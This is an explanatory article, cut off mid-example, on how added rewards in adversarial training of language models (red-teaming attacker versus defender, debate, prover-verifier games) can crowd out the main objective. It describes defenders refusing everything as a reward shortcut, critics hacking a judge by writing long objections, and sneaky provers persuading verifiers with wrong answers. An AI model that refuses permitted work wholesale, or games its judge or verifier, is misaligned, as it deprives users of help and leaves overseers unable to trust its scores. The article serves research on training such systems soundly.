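# When auxiliary rewards crowd out the main objective in adversarial training

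## Adversarial training and the rewards added to it

Adversarial training is a family of methods that improve language models by making them compete with each other. One model might write prompts to provoke another into misbehaving, attack another's answer in front of a judge, or write solutions that another has to check. Each contest is scored, and training adjusts the models to score better. These contests produce hard cases faster than any human team could write them, and when both models are trained, the cases get harder as the models improve.

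Designers of adversarial training seldom score a model on the contest alone. They add rewards for fluent language, variety, brevity, helpfulness or the right output format, each of which addresses a real defect in what training without them produces. But a model sometimes gets better at earning these added rewards while getting worse at the contest.

### From a score to an update

The underlying method is reinforcement learning, which Lambert (2025) introduces in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* with the example of a thermostat. The thermostat receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target temperature, and 0 otherwise. At first it turns the heater on and off at random, but over many trials it shifts towards the choices that brought reward, and it ends up heating the room when the room is cold. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each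 action in each situation.

When the policy is a language model, the situation is a prompt, the action is the entire response, and the reward is usually one number for the whole response. The model writes by repeatedly assigning probabilities to possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) and sampling one, so the same prompt can produce different responses. Training samples several responses, scores them, and adjusts the probabilities to make the better ones more likely. It never shows the model the response it should have written, so the model can't learn from a good response that it never samples.

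A reward of 0.6 may be excellent on a hard prompt and poor on an easy one. The update therefore depends on the advantage, which is how far above or below some standard of comparison a response scored. A positive advantage makes the response's tokens more probable, a negative one makes them less probable, and an advantage of zero leaves the model unchanged.

Algorithms differ in where they get the standard of comparison. A common older practice was to train a second model, about as large as the first, to predict how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models to solve mathematics problems, introduced a cheaper way, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It draws a group of responses to the same prompt and compares them with one another:

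A_i = (r_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Here r_i is the reward of response i, and the standard deviation measures how much the rewards in the group vary. Every token in response i receives the same advantage, A_i.

Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, applied the formula in a very simple setting. A model wrote 16 attacks for each harmful request, and each attack scored 1 if it worked and 0 if it did not. If 4 of the 16 work, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If only one works, its advantage is about +3.87 and each failure's is about −0.26, so a rare success is reinforced much more strongly. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, every score equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that request.

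### Attacker against defender

Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it. People can do this by hand, but it is slow and somewhat expensive. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) instead used a model trained with reinforcement learning. The attacker writes a prompt and the defender answers it. A judge, usually a classifier or another language model, then scores the answer for harm. The attacker's main objective is to find real failures, and its contest reward is the judge's score.

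The defender may stay fixed, or it may train too, using the opposite of the attacker's score. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Microsoft in which the attacker earns a score A for drawing out harmful content and the defender earns 1 − A. Each stays fixed while the other trains. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a single model for both roles. The defender's main objective is to respond safely to whatever the attacker sends.

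Rewarding an attacker only for success does not encourage it to write in recognisable language. A string of nonsense that makes the defender fail earns the full reward, though it is a poor guide to what real users might type. The common remedy is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which grows as the attacker's token probabilities drift away from those of a reference model that writes ordinary text. *DiveR-CT* (2024), a paper on making attacks more varied, also describes a separate penalty for gibberish.

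Repetition is harder to fix. The hundredth rewording of one trick is nearly worthless as a test, yet it earns the same reward as the first. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) suggest two causes in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*. First, reward maximisation makes a successful prompt more likely each time it appears, until the attacker produces little else. Second, the reward doesn't favour prompts the attacker has not tried, so even an attacker that keeps some randomness can keep reusing the same few. The 2022 attacker had already settled on one successful pattern, and in *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) the attacker's prompts became very narrow in range once the experimenters removed the reward for diversity.

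A heavier KL penalty is a poor fix because it keeps the attacker close to a reference model that may be bad at attacking. Hong and colleagues therefore add an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness in the attacker's output, and novelty rewards, which favor prompts that differ from those it has already written. They measure this difference by overlap in wording and by the similarity of embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a sentence means. The novelty reward for any one trick therefore shrinks as the attacker repeats it.

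Rewards of this kind tend to need further rewards or penalties to prevent unwanted behavior. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, reward an attack for differing in style from the attacker's earlier attempts. They found that adding arbitrary text is an easy way to make an attack look different, so they added a length penalty. Another reason for the penalty is that ordinary people are more likely to stumble on short, simple attacks. A further reward keeps each attack close to an example written for its goal, and because the examples vary, the attacks should too.

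The judge scores the defender's answer, so the attacker gets no direct information about the quality of its own prompt. Early in training, when hardly any attack works, it gets almost no information at all. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore add shaping rewards, which are intermediate rewards that make a task easier to learn. They score the prompt for coherence, faithfulness to the objective and adherence to the assigned strategy. For attackers that reason before they write, they also score the reasoning, because such models often recognise the task as adversarial and hold back, or reason at length without focus.

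The defender can also take a shortcut by refusing everything. Liu and colleagues prove that at equilibrium, the point where neither side can gain by changing strategy alone, the defender answers every prompt safely. Their proof assumes that a bare refusal is safe but low-quality and scores zero, so a model that refused every prompt would satisfy the same guarantee while being useless. To prevent this, Bullwinkel and colleagues mix harmless requests into the defender's training and reward helpful answers to them. In Liu and colleagues' game, the attacker also disguises harmless requests as suspicious ones and wins if the defender refuses them. They also reward the attacker for preserving the intent of the original request, so that the defender keeps seeing a balanced mixture of harmful and harmless requests, and reward both sides for keeping their private reasoning separate from the text the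 opponent reads.

### Generator against critic

Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, is a way to supervise a model that knows more than its supervisor. A judge who could not find the flaw in an argument may still recognise it once an opponent points it out. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained models at Google DeepMind on a simple version. A generator solves a mathematics problem, and a critic argues against the solution. A weaker judge model, which is not trained, reads both and votes eight times on whether the generator's answer is correct. The generator's reward r is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic receives 1 − r. If the generator wins the vote six to two, it receives 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. A longer version lets the generator reply before the vote.

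The main objective is to expose real errors and thereby get correct solutions. The contest reward is only a proxy for this objective. The debaters' rewards don't use an answer key, because the training is meant to prepare for tasks that have none. The critic gets its share of the reward by persuading the judge that a solution is wrong, whether or not it is. If the judge has a weakness, such as favoring long and detailed objections, the critic can win by exploiting it without finding a single mistake, which is called judge hacking.

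In early trials without a length limit, the critiques kept growing and the critic won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues therefore set a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words and penalized critiques in proportion to how far they exceeded it. They acknowledge that a critic with so little room may be unable to explain a subtle error properly.

Format rewards train the players to write responses that a program can parse. Both players reason privately before they write the part that the judge sees, and the program has to find where the reasoning ends and which line contains the final answer. A response that breaks the template can disrupt the whole procedure, even if its mathematics is good. A player that fails to produce a valid reasoning section therefore receives −1 in place of its entire reward, and a generator that doesn't mark its final answer also gets a negative score.

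### Prover against verifier

The prover–verifier game, which Anil and colleagues connected with AI alignment in 2021, concerns solutions that someone else can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to grade-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). The prover writes a solution, and the verifier, a smaller model, estimates whether the answer is right. The prover earns reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions when its role is helpful, and with incorrect ones when its role is sneaky. Between rounds of prover training, a new verifier learns from a mixture of earlier correct and incorrect solutions, labeled using an answer key.

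In prover-verifier training, the main objective is a correct answer, and an answer key is enough to reward that directly, without an adversary. But the key covers only the final line, so this reward doesn't constrain the reasoning before it. Provers trained on correctness alone drifted into long solutions that people could hardly follow. The auxiliary reward is the verifier's approval. To make that approval meaningful, a sneaky prover gives the verifier plausible wrong solutions, from which it learns to tell sound arguments from merely persuasive ones.

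Correctness and checkability are separate properties. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) defines a prover as correct if its answers are always right. The prover is checkable if there is a verifier that it can always convince when its answer is right and that never accepts a wrong answer, even when given an adversarial proof. A model may give valid, easily checked proofs for some problems and wrong answers to others, or it may answer every problem correctly in a form that nobody can follow.

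| Setup | Main objective | Usual auxiliary rewards | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker (against defender) | Find real failures | KL and gibberish penalties; novelty and entropy bonuses; length penalty; prompt-quality score | Keep attacks readable and varied; discourage padding; give feedback while successes are rare |
| Defender (against attacker) | Answer safely under attack | Helpfulness on harmless requests; format reward | Prevent blanket refusal; keep private reasoning apart from the answer |
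| Generator against critic, before a judge | Expose real errors and so reach correct solutions | Word limits; format penalties | Stop critiques from growing; keep responses machine-readable |
| Prover against verifier | Give correct answers | Verifier's approval | Keep solutions easy to check |

### One number for everything

The update needs a single score for each response, and the usual way to get one is a weighted sum:

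R = r_main + w1·r1 + w2·r2 + ...

The first term, r_main, is the reward for the main objective. The others are the auxiliary rewards, each multiplied by a weight that the designer fixes before training, and a penalty is a term that lowers the total. Hong and colleagues use this form, with attack success as the main reward and separate weights on the KL penalty, the entropy bonus and each novelty reward. Liu and colleagues also use a sum, but the size of each bonus serves as its weight. Beutel and colleagues instead multiply their rewards, so that an attacker cannot make up for a low reward on one by earning a high reward on another. Bullwinkel and colleagues put each reward on a common scale before adding.

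The designer decides which term is r_main by asking which reward they would keep if they could keep only one. The advantage formula doesn't distinguish r_main from the other terms. It compares each response's R with the R of the other responses in the group, and the update raises or lowers probabilities accordingly. A fluent, original, well-formatted attack that fails can therefore score higher than a clumsy one that works, and the update then makes the failed attack more likely. The auxiliary rewards are also often easier to earn, since a pretrained model can write a fluent sentence at the start of training but may need thousands of attempts to beat a capable opponent.

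## What crowding out is, and how a bonus changes which behaviour is best

An auxiliary reward crowds out the main objective when adding it to training raises the auxiliary score but leaves the model worse at the main objective than the same training without it. Showing this requires two training runs that differ only in the bonus, with the same starting model and the same number of updates. Both trained models are then scored on the same test by something other than the training judge.

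A fall in the attacker's success rate during a single run is weak evidence of crowding out, because the rate can also fall when the defender improves. This happened in the self-play game that Liu and colleagues built, as they intended. Scoring each attacker against its own defender is also misleading. An attacker that has stopped looking for real weaknesses trains a weak defender, so its success rate against that defender may still look respectable. Attackers should therefore be compared against the same defenders, preferably ones that none of them trained against.

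The amount of training matters because some bonuses help only later in training. A novelty reward may slow an attacker's progress for the first hundred updates but put it ahead after a thousand. Crowding out also requires the auxiliary score to rise, because if both scores fall, unstable training is the more likely explanation.

### Neighbouring problems

Judge hacking also damages the main objective, but through the main reward itself, so removing every auxiliary reward would not stop it. The recorded contest score rises while real performance stagnates or falls. A second judge that took no part in training can expose this gap. Liu and colleagues ran this check on their defender. They trained one version with the classifier WildGuard as judge and another with Qwen3Guard, from a different model family, and the Qwen3Guard version did better on 8 of 11 measures. If the gains had come from exploiting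 WildGuard's quirks, training with another judge should have made the WildGuard scores worse. They also found improvements on benchmarks with fixed labels and under attacks that other judges scored.

The two problems can occur together. A clarity bonus might teach a debater to write polished prose that the judge mistakes for sound argument. The contest score then goes up, so detecting the harm requires an independent measure and a comparison with a run without the bonus. This counts as crowding out, though a better judge might fix it as effectively as a smaller bonus would.

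Loss of diversity is the opposite problem, in which the contest reward displaces something else the designer wanted. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, its success stayed high, but 86.3% of its attacks used just one of 35 listed tactics. The most common tactic of the attacker trained by self-play made up no more than 30% of its attacks. The fixed-defender attacker also became less faithful to the requests it was rewriting, and only about 60% of its rewrites preserved the original intent. It succeeded partly by neglecting diversity and faithfulness, which auxiliary rewards are meant to protect.

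A designer may also knowingly give up some of the main objective. After self-play alone, the largest model in the same experiments gave harmful answers to 27.2% of the adversarial prompts in one benchmark, down from 74.2% before training. But its score on AlpacaEval-2, a test of ordinary instruction-following, fell from 36.9 to 21.0. Adding supervised training on ordinary conversations raised that score to 38.1, but it also raised the share of harmful answers to 37.2%. (The addition was a separate training loss, not a reward, but the trade-off is the same.) The results have the same pattern as crowding out, but the trade-off was deliberate because the designers measured the increase in harmful answers and accepted it.

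### Two attackers and one weight

A small example shows how a loss can arrive without anyone choosing it. Suppose an attacker can learn either of two policies. Policy A writes clumsy prompts that succeed 20% of the time and have a fluency score of 0.40. Policy B writes lovely prompts, with a fluency score of 0.95, that succeed 2% of the time. The reward is 1 for a success, plus the fluency score multiplied by a weight w, so the average rewards are:

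A: 0.20 + 0.40w

B: 0.02 + 0.95w

B loses 0.18 on success and gains 0.55w on fluency, so it becomes the better policy once w exceeds 0.18/0.55, or about 0.33. A weight of 0.2 seems to leave a decent margin.

Now the defender improves, and A succeeds 5% of the time and B 0.5%, each a quarter of its previous rate. The prompts are as fluent as before. The gap in success rates has shrunk to 0.045, so the threshold falls to 0.045/0.55, or about 0.08, and the weight of 0.2 is well above it.

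| Policy | Defender | Success rate | Fluency | Average reward at w = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Original | 20% | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| B | Original | 2% | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| A | Improved | 5% | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| B | Improved | 0.5% | 0.95 | 0.195 |

The best policy has changed from A to B, although the reward function is the same. As the opponent in a contest improves, the model earns less of the main reward, so a fixed bonus weight does not stay safe. In training on a fixed set of mathematics problems, by contrast, the main reward gets easier to earn as the model learns.

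The defender's improvement lowers the attacker's success rate from 20% to 5%, and the attacker's change of policy lowers it further to 0.5%. That change would be easy to miss in the training log, because the defender's improvement would seem to explain the whole drop. The definition therefore calls for a second run without the bonus, in which the attacker would still succeed 5% of the time.

A smaller weight delays the problem. With w = 0.05, A remains the better policy until its success rate falls to about 3%, assuming that B's falls in proportion. Not every improvement in the defender causes the problem. If the defender had learned to block B's attacks and none of A's, the gap in success would have widened and the threshold would have gone up. The threshold depends on the difference between the competing policies' success rates, which tends to shrink when success becomes rare for all of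 them.

When the attacker is weak, a helpfulness bonus can more easily make carelessness the defender's best behaviour. Suppose a careful defender is safe against 90% of strong attacks and a careless one against 70%, but the careless one scores 0.10 higher on helpfulness. The careless defender earns more total reward only if the helpfulness weight exceeds 2. Against weak attacks, the two might be safe 99.5% and 98.5% of the time, and then any weight above 0.1 is enough. An attacker that drifts from A to B can therefore weaken the defender's training too, because its prompts barely separate careful defenders from careless ones.

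So far we have compared policies by their average reward, assuming that training eventually finds the one with the higher average. A bonus can also dominate individual updates well before then, particularly under group normalisation.

### Added rewards that leave the best policy alone

Some added rewards cannot change which behaviour is best, at any weight. The theory behind them came from failures in which a bonus that seemed sensible taught an agent the wrong behaviour.

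In the best-known case, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal (*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, 1998). Random riding almost never reaches a distant goal, so they also rewarded the agent for riding towards it, but they did not penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. On each lap it collected the reward while heading towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back.

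Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a row of positions leading to a goal. Every step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If each step towards the goal earns a bonus of 3, a step forward is worth +2 and a step back −1. Going back and forth then earns 1 per round trip, so an agent that does this for long enough collects more than it would by finishing.

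A bonus for staying upright could also go wrong. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), the accumulated rewards for balancing may exceed the reward for reaching the goal, especially if turning towards the goal risks a fall. Even though balancing is essential to the task, the agent could then do best by balancing forever and never reaching the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids these failures. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called the potential, to every state s. A state is the situation the agent is in, such as the bicycle's position. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an additional reward of

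F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. With γ = 1, the bonus is the change in potential, so it is positive when the agent moves to a better state and negative when it moves to a worse one. In Klassen's example, the positions on the way to the goal could have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A step forward still adds 3 to the reward, but a step back now subtracts 3, so the total reward for a round trip is −2, the same as with no bonus.

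The same cancellation happens on every possible path. On a path of three steps, with γ = 1, the added rewards are:

[Φ(s1) − Φ(s0)] + [Φ(s2) − Φ(s1)] + [Φ(s3) − Φ(s2)] = Φ(s3) − Φ(s0)

Each intermediate potential appears in the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the two cancel. They cancel even with discounting, because the γ in the formula matches the extra discount on the following step. If the potential of the final state is zero, the sum is −Φ(s0), which depends only on the agent's starting state.

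Every policy's total reward therefore shifts by the same amount, so a policy that was best before the bonus is still best with it. Klassen notes that, for the same reason, a nearly optimal policy in the modified task is also nearly optimal in the original. An inaccurate potential may slow learning badly, but it cannot change which policies are optimal.

This kind of shaping changes how soon the agent gets useful feedback. The ideal potential of a state is the total reward that an optimal agent could still expect from there. With that potential, the agent can recognize a good move from its immediate reward, without looking ahead. Designers would have to solve the task to know this quantity, so they approximate it. For an agent crossing a grid where moves sometimes go in an unintended direction, Ng and colleagues used the negative of the remaining distance divided by 0.8, where 0.8 is the average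 progress per step.

They also proved a converse, that if a bonus does not have the potential form (and is not just a rescaling of the original reward), adding it makes a worse policy optimal in some tasks. A particular bonus may still do no harm in a particular task. For example, the fluency bonus did not harm the attacker at a weight of 0.2 before the defender improved. But a designer who wants a guarantee for every task has to use the potential form or assume something more about the task.

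### Why bonuses for style or helpfulness lack this form

The condition on the final state excludes most of the auxiliary rewards in adversarial training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states that when episodes are finite, the only requirement on a potential is that it be zero in every final state. If final states had different potentials, the bonuses along a path would sum to Φ(final) − Φ(s0), and the agent would receive a larger total bonus for ending in some states than in others.

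A fluency reward is a bonus of this kind because it depends on the finished prompt and is meant to make the attacker prefer some finished prompts to others. A designer could turn fluency into a potential by rewarding the attacker as its half-written prompt became more fluent. The last step would then have to take back all the accumulated fluency reward. The attacker would get more feedback while writing but would have no reason to prefer fluent prompts.

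When the whole response counts as one action, as in the simplest uses of GRPO, even the feedback from shaping disappears. The only step goes from the prompt to the finished response, and its shaping reward is −Φ(prompt). Every response in the group receives this same amount, so subtracting the group mean removes it, and the update is exactly what it would have been without shaping.

The same choice arises with length. *Length Value Model* (2026), which trains a model to predict how much text remains to be written, contrasts two ways of using length in training. A direct length penalty changes the training objective. A potential built from the predicted length gives the model a signal at each token but, under the standard assumptions, does not reward answers for being short. A designer who wants short critiques in a debate therefore needs the direct penalty, even though it may change which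 critique is best.

The theorem doesn't cover helpfulness and clarity rewards either. It applies only to bonuses that leave the ranking of behaviors unchanged, and designers add these rewards to change which behavior is best.

Bonuses meant only as guidance often fall outside the theorem too. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) examines rewards that a language model wrote for other learning agents. These rewards did not follow the potential form, and some penalised the agent for stagnating. A bonus given at every step can favour longer episodes, because an agent stops receiving the bonus when it finishes. Giving the bonus once, at a milestone, prevents this accumulation but can still make a worse route more attractive.

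Even a bonus with the right form may lose its guarantee in practice. *TACO* (2026), a method for training models to use tools, rewards the change in an estimate of how well a task is going. This is a difference of potentials that matches the formula when γ = 1. But the method applies the signal to whole attempts under GRPO's normalisation rather than at each step, so the paper presents the theorem as an argument that the design is sound, not as a guarantee for the complete system. *HarnessMDP* (2026) proves a version of the theorem for language-model agents that work in a fixed number of steps, but its experiments set every potential to zero and reward only the final result.

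In adversarial training, the value of a state depends on the opponent, which keeps changing, so a designer might want to update the potential as training goes on. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping* says this is safe, relying on a 2012 proof by Devlin and Kudenko. *Length Value Model* warns that the standard guarantee does not directly apply if the potential changes along with the policy. These positions are compatible, because the terms still cancel if the amount subtracted when the agent leaves a state equals the amount credited when it arrived. A novelty bonus that fades as the attacker repeats itself has no matching subtraction.

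### Bonuses in a game

The 1999 theorem concerns a single agent in a world with fixed rules. In a game there may be no single best policy, because a player's best reply depends on what the others do. The nearest equivalent is a Nash equilibrium, where no player gains by changing its policy alone. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that potential-based shaping leaves these equilibria unchanged. When the other players' policies are fixed, the shaped player's total still shifts by −Φ(s0) whatever it does, so its best reply stays the same. The argument applies to any number of shaped players.

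Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, also proved the converse by showing that any bonus departing from the potential form, however slightly, changes the best choice in some game. In the game they build, one player can go to the end directly or by a detour. Let Δ be the amount by which the bonus departs from the potential form, and suppose that Δ is positive. The game's reward is Δ/2 for the direct route and zero for the detour, but adding the bonus makes the detour better by Δ/2.

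Shaping that preserves a game's equilibria can still change which one the players reach. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a game where two learners share rewards. The first learner can take a safe option with a reward of 9. Otherwise both choose between two actions, and the reward is 10 if their choices match and −10 if they don't. Without shaping, the learners settled on the best outcome 72% of the time. This rose to 100% with a potential that encouraged matching and fell to 0% with one that encouraged mismatching, which led the learners to take the safe option instead. They never settled on mismatching, because it is not an equilibrium and the potential could not make it one.

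Devlin and Kudenko then tried a bonus without the potential form, which included 30 for reaching the mismatch. A mismatch was now worth −10 + 30 = 20, twice the reward for a match, and the learners settled on it. This is a toy game between cooperating learners, so it is weak evidence of how often language models would go wrong. It does separate two effects that are easily confused. The poor potential steered the learners to an inferior equilibrium of the original game, while the bonus without the potential form created an equilibrium that the original game did not have.

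Attack and defence resemble a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' system, the attacker earns A and the defender earns 1 − A. Their rewards always add up to 1, and a game with a constant total is equivalent to a zero-sum game. A zero-sum game may have several equilibria, but Lu and colleagues note that each player's expected payoff is the same in all of them. Once the total can vary, different equilibria can have quite different payoffs.

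With a fluency bonus, the attacker earns A + wf, where f is its fluency, and the two rewards add up to 1 + wf, which varies with f. The attacker can now gain by being more fluent without the defender losing anything. Arguments that assume the two are completely opposed therefore no longer apply.

The proof of Liu and colleagues' safety theorem, for example, relies on the attacker's only objective being to lower the defender's reward. Suppose the game is at equilibrium and some prompt still makes the defender respond unsafely. The attacker could send that prompt every time and give the defender the lowest possible reward. At equilibrium the attacker must already be doing at least that well, so the defender must already be receiving the lowest reward. But the defender could do better by refusing everything, which contradicts the assumption that the game is at equilibrium.

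With a fluency bonus, the first step can fail. Suppose the bonus has a weight of 0.2. A garbled prompt that breaks the defender 5% of the time and has a fluency of 0.10 earns the attacker 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.07. A prompt with a fluency of 0.95 that never breaks the defender earns 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19, so the attacker does best by sending the fluent prompt. The defender answers it safely and already has its maximum reward. Neither side can gain by changing its behaviour, so this is an equilibrium in which the defender's weakness remains. The attacker would prefer the fluent prompt to any equally garbled prompt that worked less than 17% of the time.

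Liu and colleagues acknowledge that treating their rewards for format and preserved intent as part of the payoff would break the game's zero-sum structure. They propose treating these rewards as constraints on which policies are allowed instead. Among the allowed policies the game is still zero-sum, so the theorem still holds against every allowed attacker. In training, the rewards act as penalties for breaking the constraints. Training matches the theory exactly only as the weight on those penalties grows without limit, but the error is bounded when the weight is large enough.

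This is reasonable for format, because a response either follows the template or doesn't, and one that does can't score any higher. It is much less convincing for fluency or novelty, where a higher score is always available. A very large weight on fluency would train the attacker to maximise it above everything else. A designer could set a minimum fluency instead, but that is a different kind of reward and belongs with methods that rank objectives.

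Liu and colleagues cite the defender's rate of harmless responses, which settled near 100% in training, as evidence that the weights are large enough. That rate measures the defender only against its own training partner, and it would be just as high if the partner had stopped searching for weaknesses. Tests with outside attackers are more informative. PAIR, an automated attack that refines its prompt over several attempts, succeeded against their 7-billion-parameter model 30.5% of the time before training and 18.5% afterwards. Training clearly made the model safer but left weaknesses that an attacker could find. The experiment does not establish whether the auxiliary rewards contributed to those weaknesses.

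A strictly zero-sum reward also has faults. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that the attacker and the defender do not have exactly opposite aims. In their system, the defender should answer harmless requests helpfully and respond to harmful ones with safe, related information. If the attacker's reward were the negative of the defender's, the attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither helpful nor a good safe response. They consider this too easy for the attacker and expect such training to produce a defender that isn't robust.

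Their solution rewards the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. The attacker therefore has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other, and gibberish earns it nothing. A rewrite that changes the meaning of the original request can never beat one that preserves it. They report that the resulting defender is more helpful and harder to attack. They find a unique equilibrium under idealised conditions, but this does not guarantee a safe response to every possible prompt.

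So leaving the zero-sum form is not a mistake in itself. Paulus and colleagues changed the contest reward to describe the failures they wanted to find, and the attacker still has to beat the defender to earn it. A fluency bonus is more dangerous because the attacker can earn it even when it loses to the defender.

### Trade-offs that no weight can reach

If a weight of 0.2 is too high, choosing another may not solve the problem, because with a weighted sum there may be no weight that produces the behavior the designer wants. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) finds that most work on training language models for several objectives combines the rewards into a single number.

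The original defender could also have a third policy, C, which succeeds 10% of the time and has a fluency of 0.65. Many designers would choose C because it is much more readable than A and succeeds five times as often as B. With a weight of w on fluency, C earns 0.10 + 0.65w. It beats A only if w is above 0.40 and beats B only if w is below about 0.27. No weight satisfies both conditions, so C is never the best of the three policies.

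If we plot each policy as a point, with fluency on the horizontal axis and success on the vertical, all the points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line. The best policy is the one on the highest such line. Changing the weight changes the slope of these lines. As the slope gradually changes, the best policy switches from A directly to B. C is never best because it lies slightly below the straight line between A and B.

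The achievable policies that no other policy beats on both objectives form a frontier called the Pareto front. If the frontier bulges outwards everywhere (mathematicians call this shape concave), a tilting line can touch every part of it. If it has a dent, the line cannot touch the points inside the dent. Confusingly, papers on the subject usually call a dented frontier "non-convex" and sometimes call the dents themselves "concave". *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) gives this argument for language models and proposes changing the weights during training.

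A dent also makes the weight hard to adjust safely. As w passes 0.33, the best policy switches directly from one that succeeds 20% of the time to one that succeeds 2% of the time. A designer who raises the weight gradually may see no effect, then lose most of the attacker's ability in one step.

An important objection to this argument is that an attacker can mix policies. If it uses A about 55% of the time and B the rest, its average fluency is 0.65, the same as C's, and its average success is 11.8%, which is higher than C's. On this view, C was never worth using. *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* (2024) relies on the general result that the set of achievable averages is convex once all such randomised policies are allowed.

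The objection holds only if the designer cares about the averages themselves, rather than whether the successful attacks are fluent. Over 90% of the mixture's successful attacks come from A, and these are as clumsy as before. B's fluent but unsuccessful attacks raise the average fluency without making any useful attack more readable, whereas C's successful attacks are themselves more fluent. A weighted sum also does not keep training at the mixture. At the one weight where the mixture is optimal, A, B and every combination of them earn the same reward, and at any other weight one of the pure policies is better.

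If the learner has to settle on one fixed choice, it cannot mix options, and the dents have their full effect. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows this with a simple choice among several options, some of which are worth choosing but not optimal under any weights. In the small test environments of *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025), a learner that used weighted sums missed solutions inside the dents even with 11 different settings of the weights. Another algorithm, which keeps a list of all the undominated options instead of reducing them to one score, found most of those solutions.

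Other ways of combining the rewards can select C, such as the Chebyshev rule, which *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) describes among the alternatives to the weighted sum. It scores each policy by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point. If the ideal is 20% success with a fluency of 0.95, and a shortfall in success counts three times as much as one in fluency, the largest shortfalls are 0.55 for A, 0.54 for B and 0.30 for C, so the rule selects C. However, the standard equations of reinforcement learning require scores that add up from one step to the next, and these scores do not.

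Even under a rule that makes the right policy best, the attacker still has to learn that policy. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for learning with several objectives, found that an objective with sparse rewards is hard to optimise alongside others and may never reach its best values. Rewards for success against a strong defender are sparse, whereas the attacker earns some reward for fluency on every attempt.

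## How a small bonus takes over the learning signal

An attacker that fails on every attempt still receives fluency scores. Group normalisation can make those scores determine the whole update, even if the fluency weight is far too small to change which policy is best.

Suppose an attacker writes four prompts for one harmful request and all four fail. Their fluency scores are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. With a fluency weight of 0.01, the rewards are 0.002, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.008, with a mean of 0.005 and a standard deviation of about 0.0022. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. With a weight of 0.1, each reward is ten times as large, but so is the standard deviation, and the advantages are exactly the same. For any weight w, and fluency scores s_i with mean s̄ and standard deviation σ,

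A_i = (w·s_i − w·s̄) / (w·σ) = (s_i − s̄) / σ

The weight has cancelled out. Now let the least fluent prompt succeed, which earns it an extra 1:

| Fluency of the prompt | All fail, w = 0.01 or 0.1 | First succeeds, w = 0.01 | First succeeds, w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1.34 | +1.73 | +1.73 |
| 0.4 | −0.45 | −0.582 | −0.625 |
| 0.6 | +0.45 | −0.577 | −0.577 |
| 0.8 | +1.34 | −0.573 | −0.529 |

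With a weight of 0.01, the gap between the failed prompts with fluency 0.4 and 0.8 shrinks from 1.79 to 0.009. Raising the weight to 0.1 makes the gap about ten times wider, so the weight again works as the designer intended.

Dividing by the standard deviation is fairly harmless when the only reward is success or failure. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026), which compares GRPO with an older algorithm called PPO, points out that in groups of up to 16, any mixture of successes and failures has a standard deviation of at least 0.24. The division therefore magnifies differences at most about four times. With continuous rewards, the standard deviation has no such minimum, and in the group of four failures with a weight of 0.01, the division magnifies differences nearly 450 times.

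### Learning the worse policy

Against the improved defender, policy A from the earlier example succeeds 5% of the time with a fluency of 0.40, and policy B succeeds 0.5% of the time with a fluency of 0.95. With a fluency weight of 0.01, A's average reward is 0.054 and B's is only 0.0145, so A is the better policy.

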